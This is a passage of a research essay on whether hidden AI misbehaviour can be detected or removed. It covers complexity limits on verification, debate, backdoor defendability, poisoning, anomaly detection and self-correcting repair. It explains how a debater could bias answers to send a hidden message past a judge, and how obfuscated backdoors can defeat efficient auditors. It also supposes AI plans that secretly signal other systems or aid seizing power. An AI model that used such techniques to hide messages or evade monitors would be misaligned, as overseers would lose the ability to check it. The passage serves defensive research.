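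The defenders say that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work, just as a meaningful chance of getting caught deters much fraud. This is reasonable if people can later correct the mistakes they missed, but much less so if one hidden flaw could do irreversible harm.

### One bad input, or none

The claim that a model misbehaves on some input is an NP-type claim if an auditor can quickly recognise misbehaviour. The input that triggers the misbehaviour is the witness, and the auditor can check it by running the model once.

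Lecture notes from Harvard (2021) give the example of a bug in binary search, which looks up an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. The program in the notes finds the middle by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. An automated solver found that this fails for the positions 2³¹ and 2³¹ + 2. Their sum is too large for a 32-bit number and wraps around to 2, so the program takes the middle to be 1 instead of 2³¹ + 1. Given these positions, anyone can confirm the bug with a line of arithmetic.

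The claim that a model never misbehaves on any input is a coNP-type claim, and a verifier can't establish it by rejecting a piece of evidence of misbehavior. According to lecture slides from Stanford, a rejection means either that the answer is "no" or that somebody supplied the wrong evidence.

Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they are right, some true claims that no bad input exists have no short written proof. Interactive proofs can still establish such claims, but the prover may need exponential time.

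Some questions about neural networks are this hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves this for networks of ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero. It is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input within given limits that produces an output within given limits. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

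The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. Suppose that a, b and c are inputs that can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The network can compute "a or b or c" as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

If all three inputs are 0, this is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one input is 1, the ReLU unit outputs 0 and the result is 1. The network can represent "not a" as 1 − a. If the puzzle has 50 conditions of this kind, the last layer adds up the 50 results and reaches a total of 50 only if every condition holds. (Additional units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

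Suppose the network misbehaves only when the total is 50. A trigger is then a solution to the puzzle, and the network is safe if the puzzle has no solution. Such puzzles can represent any problem in NP, including finding the factors of a 617-digit number. An efficient method for proving every safe network safe would therefore also prove that every unsolvable puzzle has no solution.

This result is about the hardest networks, and others are easy to certify. If x and y are at most 1, then ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) cannot exceed 2, and an auditor can see this without trying any inputs. Katz and colleagues also built a verification tool and used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLU units from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions.

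An auditor could follow the defenders' advice and accept only models that come with a proof of good behaviour. This might work for a small network that controls a machine. But nobody can currently supply such a proof for large language models, or the formal definition of deception it would need, so the auditor would have to reject them all, honest or not. Developers also don't know how to turn a trained language model into an equally capable one that is easy to check, whereas a contractor can rewrite an unclear program on request. The defenders' reply is therefore much weaker for trained models than for the code or research those models produce.

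Ordinary programs can be even harder to check than networks. Fred Cohen, who studied computer viruses in the 1980s, proved that no detector can correctly classify every program as a virus or harmless. His argument resembles the one for the halting problem. A programmer can write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so either classification is wrong.

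Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. As Computer Things notes, the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs and inputs, but a method for a restricted class may still exist. A network that reads a fixed number of digits belongs to such a class, though trying every input usually takes too much computation. An AI agent that can store files, write new programs and run them with no time limit is closer to the programs in Cohen's proof.

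Even a single output can be hard to judge. A plan might contain a secret message to another AI system, and to show that it doesn't, an auditor would have to rule out every way of encoding one, which is another claim of absence. A plan might also be harmless on its own but useful as the first half of an attempt to seize power. If the auditor can't recognise misbehaviour when it happens, an input that triggers it no longer serves as a witness.

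### Correct answers from a system with another aim

Suppose an AI system has to find any one of the many marked entries in a long list. It could return one from the first half of the list to send the message "no" and one from the second half to send "yes". Every answer would be correct, so checking the answers would not reveal the message.

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show that debate leaves a similar freedom. They study the version of debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for uncertain human judgements, where Alice estimates a probability for each step and a random draw decides the outcome. The judge has to tolerate small errors because honest debaters estimate these probabilities from samples.

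Alice can use this tolerance to convey something that the judge did not ask about. In an example from Holland and colleagues, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Let Q be +1 or −1, depending on the message she wants to send. At each step she reports

reported probability = honest estimate + Δ × Q,

where Δ is a small bias. (If the result would fall below 0 or above 1, she reports 0 or 1.)

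Holland and colleagues prove that if the bias Δ is less than 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the computation gives the answer she is defending. Here d is 150 times K, the sensitivity of the computation to its human answers, so for K = 1 she can use any bias smaller than 1/2,400.

A bias this small reveals almost nothing in one step, but its effect accumulates. After T steps, it has shifted the number of ones among the random draws by about ΔT, while chance variation is on the order of √T. The message becomes readable when Δ²T is around 1, which takes roughly six million steps for Δ = 1/2,400, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that each step is uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%.

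Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a bias that persists over the last W steps. Under this rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice with a bias of 1/(d√W) or more wins at most one time in 150. With d = 150 and a window of 10,000 steps, the rule catches biases as small as 1/15,000. But the judge must audit the whole window, so a larger window means more work.

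Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied. If Alice reversed the direction of the bias on a prearranged schedule, the errors could average out to zero within the window. An accomplice who knew the schedule could still read the message.

The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that trained models behave this way, but it establishes that even a debate that reliably produces correct verdicts can't rule out that a debater has another aim. A developer using debate to argue that a model is safe would need separate evidence about the model's aims.

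### What language models verify better than they generate

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured the gap between generating and verifying factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, including that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences for each. They trained eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on these sentences. They then asked the models to state each fact, to confirm it, and to reject a false version.

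The models learned to verify the invented facts before they could generate them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to generate the invented facts before they lost the ability to verify them. But when the researchers trained the models on a new answer to a question, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one, so a lie that repeated an outdated fact could deceive them.

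Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They made false versions by changing the numbers slightly. For example, they changed a closing price by up to 2%, or a basketball score by one to ten points. These are the averages for the largest models at a low reasoning setting:

| Model | Correct answers generated | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Average of the two verification rates |
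|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |

The difference between 45% and 73% overstates GPT 5.4's advantage at verification, because random guessing would score 50% on the verification questions and almost zero on the questions that ask for an exact number. Still, 73% is well above chance, and verification can help settle disputes. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score only half the time. If two people disagree about the score of such a game, one of them is right, and they ask GPT 5.4 to verify both scores, it accepts only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

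More reasoning did not make GPT 5.4 better at catching false statements. When Davidson and colleagues raised its reasoning setting from low to medium, it accepted 90% of true statements, up from 82%, but rejected 61% of false ones, down from 64%.

The experiment supports Leike's principle for questions whose answers a model has partly learned. But an auditor has probably never seen anything about a hidden trigger, so there is nothing to recognise. Ruling out a trigger also requires a conclusion about every possible input, rather than about a single statement such as a basketball score.

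The false statements were also much easier to reject than a deceiver's would be, because Davidson and colleagues changed the numbers at random instead of looking for versions the model would accept. In a separate test, they asked whether a song had held a certain rank on a music chart in a given week. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Even these more plausible wrong answers were chosen by a fixed rule, not by searching for the model's weaknesses.

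A deceiver who can test lies on a copy of the auditor will submit only those that pass. GPT 5.4 accepted 36% of the false statements in the main test. If a deceiver could try ten lies, each with an independent 36% chance of acceptance, at least one would pass about 99% of the time. Even against a much better auditor that accepted only one lie in a thousand, the deceiver would find a lie that passes after about a thousand attempts on average.

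Training can have the same effect without any deliberate deceiver. If developers reward an AI system whenever reviewers approve of its research, they also reward errors that the reviewers miss. One participant in the debate about delegation illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ research proposals would look promising to a reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ would work. A system that picked a promising proposal at random would almost never pick one that worked. If years of additional review reduced the promising proposals to 2¹⁵⁰, the chance of success would still be one in 2⁵⁰.

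Defenders of delegation object that this argument would apply equally to human researchers, whose proposals sometimes work. Human researchers don't choose at random from everything that might persuade a reviewer, and an AI system might not either. But when reviewers trust a colleague's proposal, they rely partly on what they know about the colleague's methods and motives. They can't assume they have that knowledge about an AI system whose honesty they are trying to establish.

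## Which models allow hidden behaviour to be caught as it happens

A bank that can't tell whether its loan model contains a backdoor could still try to catch altered applications as they arrive. This is often easier, because using the backdoor means submitting a trigger, which is the witness that the backdoor exists. In the earlier example of a program whose triggers are two secret primes, finding a trigger requires factoring their product, but once a customer types one in, a single division is enough to recognise it.

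Deciding whether a given input triggers a backdoor is easier than extracting the trigger from the model, and arguably sufficient, according to *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. It is sufficient if the auditor can step in before the model's answer does harm. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) turned this task into a game and worked out which kinds of model let the auditor win.

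### The order of moves

The game concerns a class of models that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The deceiver may change the model's output on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

1. The deceiver chooses a source of inputs and an original model f from the class.
2. A random draw from that source picks the trigger x*.
3. The deceiver sees the trigger and chooses an altered model f* from the same class. The two models must disagree on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
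4. A coin flip decides whether the auditor receives the original model with a fresh random input or the altered model with the trigger.
5. The auditor says which of the two it has received.

The auditor has white-box access to the model and can draw more random inputs from the source, but the deceiver knows the auditor's method in advance. An auditor who guesses wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call a class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every deceiver.

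The auditor has a chance because the draw in step 2 is random. Suppose two loan models agree on every application except one. An auditor given one of the models and that application can't tell whether the model is the original, because a deceiver could have started from either model and produced the other.

It also matters when the trigger is drawn. In the class of models that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, a deceiver that knew the trigger from the start could choose an original that answers 1 on the trigger and an altered model that answers 1 somewhere else. Whichever way the coin fell, the auditor would almost always see a model that answers 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated input on which it answers 0, so it could do no better than guess.

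Under the actual rules, the deceiver must choose which input the original model answers with 1 before the trigger is drawn. If all inputs are equally likely, the trigger is almost certainly an input that the original model answers with 0, so the altered model must answer 1 there. An auditor that raises the alarm whenever the model answers 1 will therefore almost never be wrong.

This rule is the least realistic part of the game, because real deceivers choose their own triggers. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for models that behave well only during training, and they acknowledge that the analogy fails on the same point.

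### How flexible the class is

Whether the auditor can win depends on how freely the models in a class can combine answers. The standard measure of this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

Suppose every model in a class approves a loan if the applicant's income is above some limit, and the models differ only in the limit. For any single applicant, some model approves and another rejects. But for applicants who earn $30,000 and $50,000, no model approves the poorer one and rejects the richer one, so the VC dimension is 1. If the models instead approve incomes between a lower and an upper limit, they can produce all four combinations of decisions for two applicants. With three applicants, no model approves the poorest and the richest while rejecting the one in the middle,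 so the VC dimension of this class is 2.

A high VC dimension helps the deceiver because it lets the deceiver change a model's answer on one input without changing its answers on others. Suppose the dimension is 101 and the deceiver may change 1% of inputs. The deceiver picks 100 inputs on which the class of models can produce any combination of answers, makes those inputs equally likely, and chooses the original model at random from those combinations. It then reverses the model's answer on only one of these inputs, the trigger. The other 99 answers give no information about what the trigger's answer should be, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power can only guess whether it was reversed.

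Christiano and colleagues prove that such an auditor's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension and Θ(dε) stands for a quantity that lies between two fixed multiples of dε when d is large. Confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d. A deceiver who changes fewer answers is easier to catch in this game, although the same restraint makes a backdoor harder to find with spot checks.

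### Relearning the model and taking a vote

In the proof, the auditor predicts what the original model would have answered. If the prediction differs from the answer it sees, the auditor concludes that it is looking at the trigger.

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs and record the suspect model's answers.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict, from these examples alone, the answer on the input in question.
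3. Repeat with fresh examples, r times in all.
4. Raise the alarm if more than half of the predictions differ from the suspect model's answer.

Each prediction can go wrong for two reasons. The examples may include an input whose answer the deceiver changed, which becomes more likely as m grows. Or the learning algorithm may make a mistake even with clean examples. An algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth keeps the average rate of such mistakes at or below d/m, a bound that falls as m grows. Christiano and colleagues set m at about 1/(5ε), so the chance that a sample contains any changed answer is at most one in five.

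Voting nearly eliminates the errors from changed answers, because each round uses a fresh sample and most samples are clean. It can't eliminate the learning algorithm's own mistakes, since some inputs may be hard to predict in every round. The trigger is unlikely to be one of these inputs because it is drawn at random after the deceiver chooses the original model, but a deceiver who could choose the trigger would look for one.

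With enough votes, the auditor wrongly flags an ordinary input with probability at most 2d/m and misses the trigger with probability at most about 4d/m. The coin flip makes the two cases equally likely, so the auditor wins with probability at least about 1 − 3d/m.

For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, m is about 200,000 and 3d/m is 300/200,000, or 0.15%, so the auditor's confidence is about 99.85%. The proof's formula suggests that 2,000 votes would be enough, or about 400 million examples in total. No method can exceed about 99.995% confidence for these values, because the deceiver can use a version of the strategy with 100 equally likely inputs.

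These percentages assume that half of the auditor's cases are triggers, but a bank might see one trigger in a million applications. The bound on false alarms is 0.1% in this example, so the bank might have to investigate as many as 1,000 honest applications for each altered one. That may be acceptable for loans, but less so for a system that has to act within milliseconds.

The bound is much more demanding for large networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the research took place, notes in a companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With a billion parameters, 99% confidence would require about 300 billion examples per vote, and the deceiver could change at most about seven answers in ten trillion. ARC adds that networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds imply,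 and this would also help the auditor.

Relearning isn't the only method that works. The auditor can also draw one substitute model h at random, with probability proportional to

P(h) × e^(−m·|h − f′|),

where f′ is the suspect model, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two models disagree, and P(h) is a starting weight that the auditor assigns to each model. It then raises the alarm if the substitute disagrees with the suspect model on the input in question. The substitutes are close enough to f′ to be accurate on most inputs, yet varied enough that a change to a few answers hardly affects the draw. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but this method needs a single draw instead of many rounds of learning. Christiano and colleagues hope that developers could approximate it by randomly varying the weights of the model they already have.

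### Auditors with limited time

The algorithm behind the d/m bound takes exponential time, so a practical auditor needs a faster one. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any model in the class to produce, with high probability, a program that agrees with the model on nearly all inputs. This must hold for every source of inputs. An auditor can use such an algorithm in the voting method, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as ε is smaller than one over a certain polynomial.

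An auditor can sometimes defend a class of models that nobody can learn efficiently, at least in a setting where all programs can consult a shared source of random answers. One example is a class of 2ⁿ models whose answers are all independent coin flips. These models can't be learned efficiently, because a model's answers on some inputs don't help to predict the rest. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the deceiver has no altered model that differs from the original on only a small share. The auditor therefore wins by never raising the alarm. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is contrived.

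Decision trees are a more natural case where defence takes less computation than learning. A decision tree reads one digit of the input at a time, going left on a 0 and right on a 1, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the auditor only needs to count how many different digits the tree reads before reaching a leaf, and raise the alarm if there are too many.

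Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the auditor raises the alarm at 17 digits or more. A leaf that deep receives at most one in 131,072 (2¹⁷) inputs. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, together they would receive less than 1% of inputs, so false alarms are rare.

The trigger lands on a deep leaf in the altered tree because the original and altered trees can disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Since they disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If the original tree reads a digits on the way to its leaf and the altered tree reads b, these inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of the total, so 1/2^(a+b) can't exceed ε. If ε is one in ten billion, a + b must be at least 34. The trigger is a random input, so a is at most 16 in more than 99% of games, and in those games b is at least 18. The auditor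 detects this in about the time it takes to evaluate the tree once, without drawing any examples.

As far as Christiano and colleagues know, nobody has determined whether an efficient algorithm can learn decision trees from uniformly random examples alone. Their proof also depends on the inputs being uniformly random, which loan applications are not. Many ordinary customers might reach the same deep leaf of a bank's tree because their answers tend to be correlated.

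The decision-tree auditor does so little work because the input determines which leaf it has to examine. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that waiting for the input can also help the defender in a related game. The attacker sends a batch of questions designed to make a model answer wrongly, without planting anything in the model beforehand. The defender has to answer most of the questions correctly or notice that the batch is unusual.

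Gluch and colleagues construct a task on which an attacker who draws only about √K examples, up to a logarithmic factor, can defeat any defender who publishes a fixed model trained on about K examples. A defender who draws about √K more examples after the questions arrive, or roughly 1,000 when K = 1,000,000, can withstand attackers with about K. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and they designed the task for this purpose, so the result doesn't show how much waiting helps on ordinary tasks.

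### A trigger that the auditor can't recognise

Boolean circuits, built from simple logical operations, can express roughly what neural networks can. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This means that an efficient auditor can do only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

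The deceiver uses a pseudorandom function, a program whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. In some of these functions, the owner can "puncture" the key at one input. The punctured key still computes the correct output at every other input, but the function's true output at the punctured input looks random even to someone who has the punctured key.

The original model is an obfuscated program that contains the full key. Once the random draw has picked the trigger, the deceiver punctures the key at that input, then writes and obfuscates a second program. This program stores the wrong answer for the trigger in its code and uses the punctured key on every other input.

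An efficient auditor can't tell the original program from the deceiver's because both are indistinguishable from a third program, which contains the punctured key and stores the correct answer for the trigger. The third program behaves exactly like the original on every input, so no efficient auditor can tell those two apart after obfuscation. It differs from the deceiver's program only in the stored answer, and to tell which answer is correct, an auditor would have to predict a value that looks like a coin flip to anyone with the punctured key.

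The altered circuit differs from the original on one of 2ⁿ inputs, so an auditor with unlimited computing power would win almost every time by relearning and voting. An efficient auditor can collect enough examples for that method but can't learn a pseudorandom function from them.

Unlike a secret prime, this trigger isn't a witness, because the auditor can't tell that the model's answer is wrong without knowing the right one. The deceiver removed that information when it punctured the key, but an auditor with the original key could compute the right answer immediately. ARC therefore suggests studying versions of the game in which the auditor can see the computation that produced the altered model.

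In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov and colleagues call the assumptions behind indistinguishability obfuscation well founded. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for every circuit, so there may still be methods that work for the circuits people actually train.

### Backdoors planted through training data

The deceiver in the game can write the altered model directly. Someone who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits what they can hide.

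Suppose a deceiver uses a secret rule to label examples as triggers or other inputs, and training on them produces a model that misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally otherwise. The model has learned the rule from the examples, since anyone can identify triggers by checking whether the model misbehaves. An auditor with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good classifier for triggers. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the deceiver's training will fail too.

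Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a single secret position was at least 512. Another rule multiplied each number by its own secret number and added the results, and the sequence was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. Cryptographers believe that rules like the second are hard to learn when the sequences are long enough, and the usual training methods already fail to learn them at length 16. Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice.

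The table gives the accuracy of the poisoned model and of the auditor's classifier on new inputs, where guessing would score 50%. Ranges cover the four models, and single figures are averages over them.

| Secret rule | Poisoned model | Auditor's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret multipliers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
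| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word choice | 90% | 88% |

With the 16 multipliers, the models sorted 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. A deceiver who needed only a few triggers could perhaps still use memorised ones, though an auditor could block each one after its first use.

The argument assumes the auditor has a large set of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which auditors rarely have. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining representative examples is a separate problem and tests one way to do it. In this test, the triggers were texts containing all k secret strings. An existing tool searched the poisoned model for strings that seemed to trigger the hidden behaviour, and the auditor labelled texts by running the model on them. With one or two secret strings,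 this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the auditor typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a deceiver who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers used in training or designs the training inputs around the secret rule. The firm that trains the bank's loan model could do any of these, so the theorem offers more protection against outsiders who slip bad examples into a data set than against a dishonest trainer.

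### Examining how the model reached its answer

The decision-tree auditor looks at how the tree arrived at this answer and never runs the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and hope to find them for classes of model that nobody can learn efficiently.

The auditor might try something similar on a Boolean formula, a circuit where each operation's result feeds into only one other operation. The auditor would record which combination of 0s and 1s each operation receives on the suspect input, then check how often the operation receives that combination on random inputs. A very rare combination would suggest a trigger.

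Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this approach. The original model reads n digits and answers 1 if the last two are both 1. The altered model keeps a running value, which starts as the first digit. It then goes through the digits from the second to the second-last. At each one, the running value becomes 1 if that digit is 1 and either the running value was already 1 or the last digit of the input is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. The model outputs the final running value.

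If the last digit is 1, the running value copies each digit in turn, so the answer matches the original's. If the last digit is 0, the running value stays at 1 only while every digit so far has been 1. The models therefore disagree on only one input, a string of 1s that ends in a 0.

On that input, the running value is 1 throughout. The running value is also 1 on at least a quarter of random inputs, nearly always because the last digit is 1, and every operation receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight. The trigger therefore looks normal to an auditor who checks one operation at a time. It is unusual because the running value stays at 1 while the last digit is 0, and no single operation reveals this.

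The same model has a simpler form, which answers 1 if the last two digits are both 1 or if all digits except the last are 1. For 21 digits, the check that the first 20 are all 1 succeeds on about one in a million random inputs, so the trigger would stand out. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence might first rewrite the formula. But a formula can have very many equivalent forms, and multiplying one out can make it exponentially longer, so the auditor would need a way to find a form that exposes the trigger.

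Nobody has settled whether formulas of polynomial size are efficiently defendable. They can compute the same functions as shallow circuits, whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. An efficient learning algorithm for this class would break the standard cryptographic assumption that cube roots are hard to compute modulo a product of two secret primes, so relearning and voting is probably not an option. A positive answer would give Christiano and colleagues an example they still lack, a natural class that auditors can defend efficiently but probably can't learn efficiently.

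*Returning to ARC*, a post by ARC's executive director, describes the organisation's research agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect misaligned behaviour. Experiments so far have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to flag inputs that differ substantially from those in a trusted training environment. They tested many kinds of detector on language models that behave differently when certain cues appear. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that high-stakes uses probably require better methods.

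In the formal game, every input that isn't the trigger comes from the same source as the auditor's examples. A deployed model also receives harmless inputs of new kinds, such as a loan application from an industry that didn't exist when the bank collected its data. The model may process such an application unusually, and a detector that looks for unusual processing will then flag it along with the triggers.

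## Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

A bank that screens loan applications for backdoor triggers has to investigate every false alarm. It could instead process all applications in a way that would stop a backdoor from working if the model had one. For some kinds of model, this is possible even when no efficient test could reveal the backdoor.

### Asking the program a different question

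Suppose a program should compute a linear function f, meaning that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), but gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs. A deceiver chose those inputs, and a customer needs the answer for an input x that may be one of them. The customer can pick a random input r, run the program on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. If both answers are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x).

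For example, let f(x) = 3x with all arithmetic modulo 101, and suppose the program is wrong only at 50, where the right answer is 49. The customer wants f(50) and draws r = 40. The program gives 68 for 50 + 40 = 90 and 19 for 40, so the customer gets the right answer, 68 − 19 = 49, without running the program on 50. The method fails only if r is 50 or 0, which happens about 2% of the time.

The same bound holds for any linear function and any x. Since r is equally likely to be any input, so is x + r, and each of the two runs has a 1% chance of giving a wrong answer. If the customer repeats the procedure with 21 fresh values of r and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is below one in ten trillion.

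Spot checks almost never find a rare trigger, but they can show that the program is right on about 99% of random inputs, which is enough for self-correction to extend that accuracy to the inputs the deceiver chose. The customer never looks inside the program, so obfuscating it would not help the deceiver. But the program must not store earlier queries. If it did, it could subtract r from x + r, recognise x, and falsify its second answer.

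### What a repair has to guarantee

Computer scientists developed self-correction for faulty programs in the 1980s. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies it to trained models that may contain backdoors. The paper repeats a comparison by Or Zamir, one of the researchers behind the 2022 backdoor theorems. Zamir compared the method to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

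The repaired model must be accurate on average and essentially the same as a model from a "canonical" source, which the customer defines without reference to the suspect model. One possible source is honest training. The repaired model doesn't have to be right on every input, since even an honest model makes mistakes. It may still misjudge a particular applicant, but the deceiver had essentially no influence over which one.

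The guarantee has two conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the customer can test on random labelled examples. The true answers must also nearly follow a formula of some known, simple kind, and the customer usually has to assume this. A deceiver who controls only the model can't make that assumption false, because it is about facts in the world, such as how income relates to missed payments.

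This setup is closer to the bank's situation than the detection game of Christiano and colleagues is, because the source of inputs is fixed and the deceiver picks the trigger.

### Repairing a whole model

A global repair produces a complete new model. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to do this when the true answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function. Suppose each input is a list of yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and −1. A parity is the product of some of these answers, and every function of the list is a weighted sum of parities. A function is Fourier-heavy if every parity's weight is either zero or at least a certain size. For example, the rule "approve if at least two of the answers a, b and c are yes" can be written as

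½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc,

which is 1 for approval and −1 for rejection. Four parities have weights of size ½, and all others have weight zero.

Suppose the application form has 1,000 questions and the bank doesn't know which three matter. The suspect model follows the rule except on 0.1% of possible applications. The bank can repair it in three steps:

1. Query the suspect model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, an efficient method for finding every parity with a large weight.
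2. Estimate the weights of those parities from fresh, trustworthy labelled examples.
3. Build a new model that adds up the weighted parities and approves the loan if the total is positive.

Changing 0.1% of a model's answers moves each weight by at most 0.002, so the first step almost certainly finds the same four parities whatever the deceiver did. The new weights come only from the bank's own examples. Even someone with unlimited computing power therefore could not tell from the new model whether the old one had a backdoor.

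Fourier-heavy functions also include shallow decision trees. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of input variables n, repair takes polynomial time, while the standard method for learning such trees from random examples takes roughly n^(log n) steps. But for 1,024 variables and trees of depth 10, the theorem applies only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. To be 95% confident that the model is that accurate, the bank would have to test it on more than 100 million correctly labelled cases and find no errors.

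### Repairing one answer at a time

A local repair computes a clean answer for one input, which can take much less computation than rebuilding the model. Goldwasser and colleagues give local repairs for models that output numbers, starting with the case where the true answers nearly follow a linear formula.

The simple form of self-correction doesn't work here because real quantities don't wrap around as numbers modulo 101 do. If a form accepts incomes up to $200,000 and the applicant earns $150,000, adding a random income usually gives a total above the limit. Even a total within the limit isn't uniformly random, so the deceiver may have corrupted many of the possible totals.

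The repair therefore uses two random points that lie on a straight line with the input in question. The customer draws them so that each point, on its own, is a uniformly random input, so the suspect model is probably accurate on both. The customer draws a line through the model's two answers, extends it to estimate the answer at the original input, repeats this with fresh points, and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the customer needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear formula from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

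However, this method magnifies small errors. In a ball of 100 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. If the input is at the centre, both random points are probably near the surface and very close together, so a small error in either answer causes a large error at the centre. To guarantee an answer within $1,000 when n = 100, the theorem requires the suspect model to be within 50 cents on nearly all inputs. The deceiver can still choose where the answer falls within the $1,000 margin.

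If the noise in the true data is benign, the customer can use labelled examples to measure the deceiver's bias and subtract it. The repaired answer for each input is then right on average, although the deceiver can still make it more variable.

For polynomials of degree d, the customer draws d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through the answers. The errors grow much faster. With n = 100 and d = 2, guaranteeing an answer to within $1,000 would require the suspect model to be accurate to less than a millionth of a dollar.

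| Formula that the true answers nearly follow | What the customer gets | Labelled examples needed for the repair | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy | Whole model | Yes | Statistically indistinguishable from a clean model |
| Linear | One answer | No | Within 20n times the suspect model's usual error |
| Linear, with benign noise | One answer | Yes | Error grows by about n^0.9, with no bias |
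| Polynomial of degree d | One answer | No | Within 4(80nd²)^d times the suspect model's usual error |

Some of this growth is unavoidable if the repaired answer has to be close to the true formula. Suppose the inputs come from a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and the true formula is either 0 everywhere or 1 − (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²). The second formula gives 1 at the centre, but at a random point it gives less than 0.01, except with probability below 1 in 10²¹. A suspect model that always outputs 0 is therefore accurate to within 0.01 almost everywhere under either formula, and querying it any number of times cannot determine which answer is right at the centre.

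### Why repair needs structure

All these repairs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range, but loan applications are not. A result by Vitaly Feldman implies that the customer must still assume something about the source of inputs. If a repair method had to work for every source, repairing the suspect model by querying it would be essentially no easier than learning a new one from random examples.

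The true answers must also have some structure. If they were independent coin flips, the model's answers on other inputs would give no information about the one being checked. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader kinds of structure, common in real data, would also allow repair. They suggest that a customer who can read the model's weights might do better than their methods, which only query the model.

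### Adding noise to the input

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues analyses a simpler defence, which averages the model's answers over random inputs near the original. Suppose a model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, and the bank averages the scores for random amounts within $500 of the requested one. If a customer activates the backdoor by asking for $20,037 instead of $20,000, the averages for the two requests cover almost the same amounts, so they can differ by at most 0.037.

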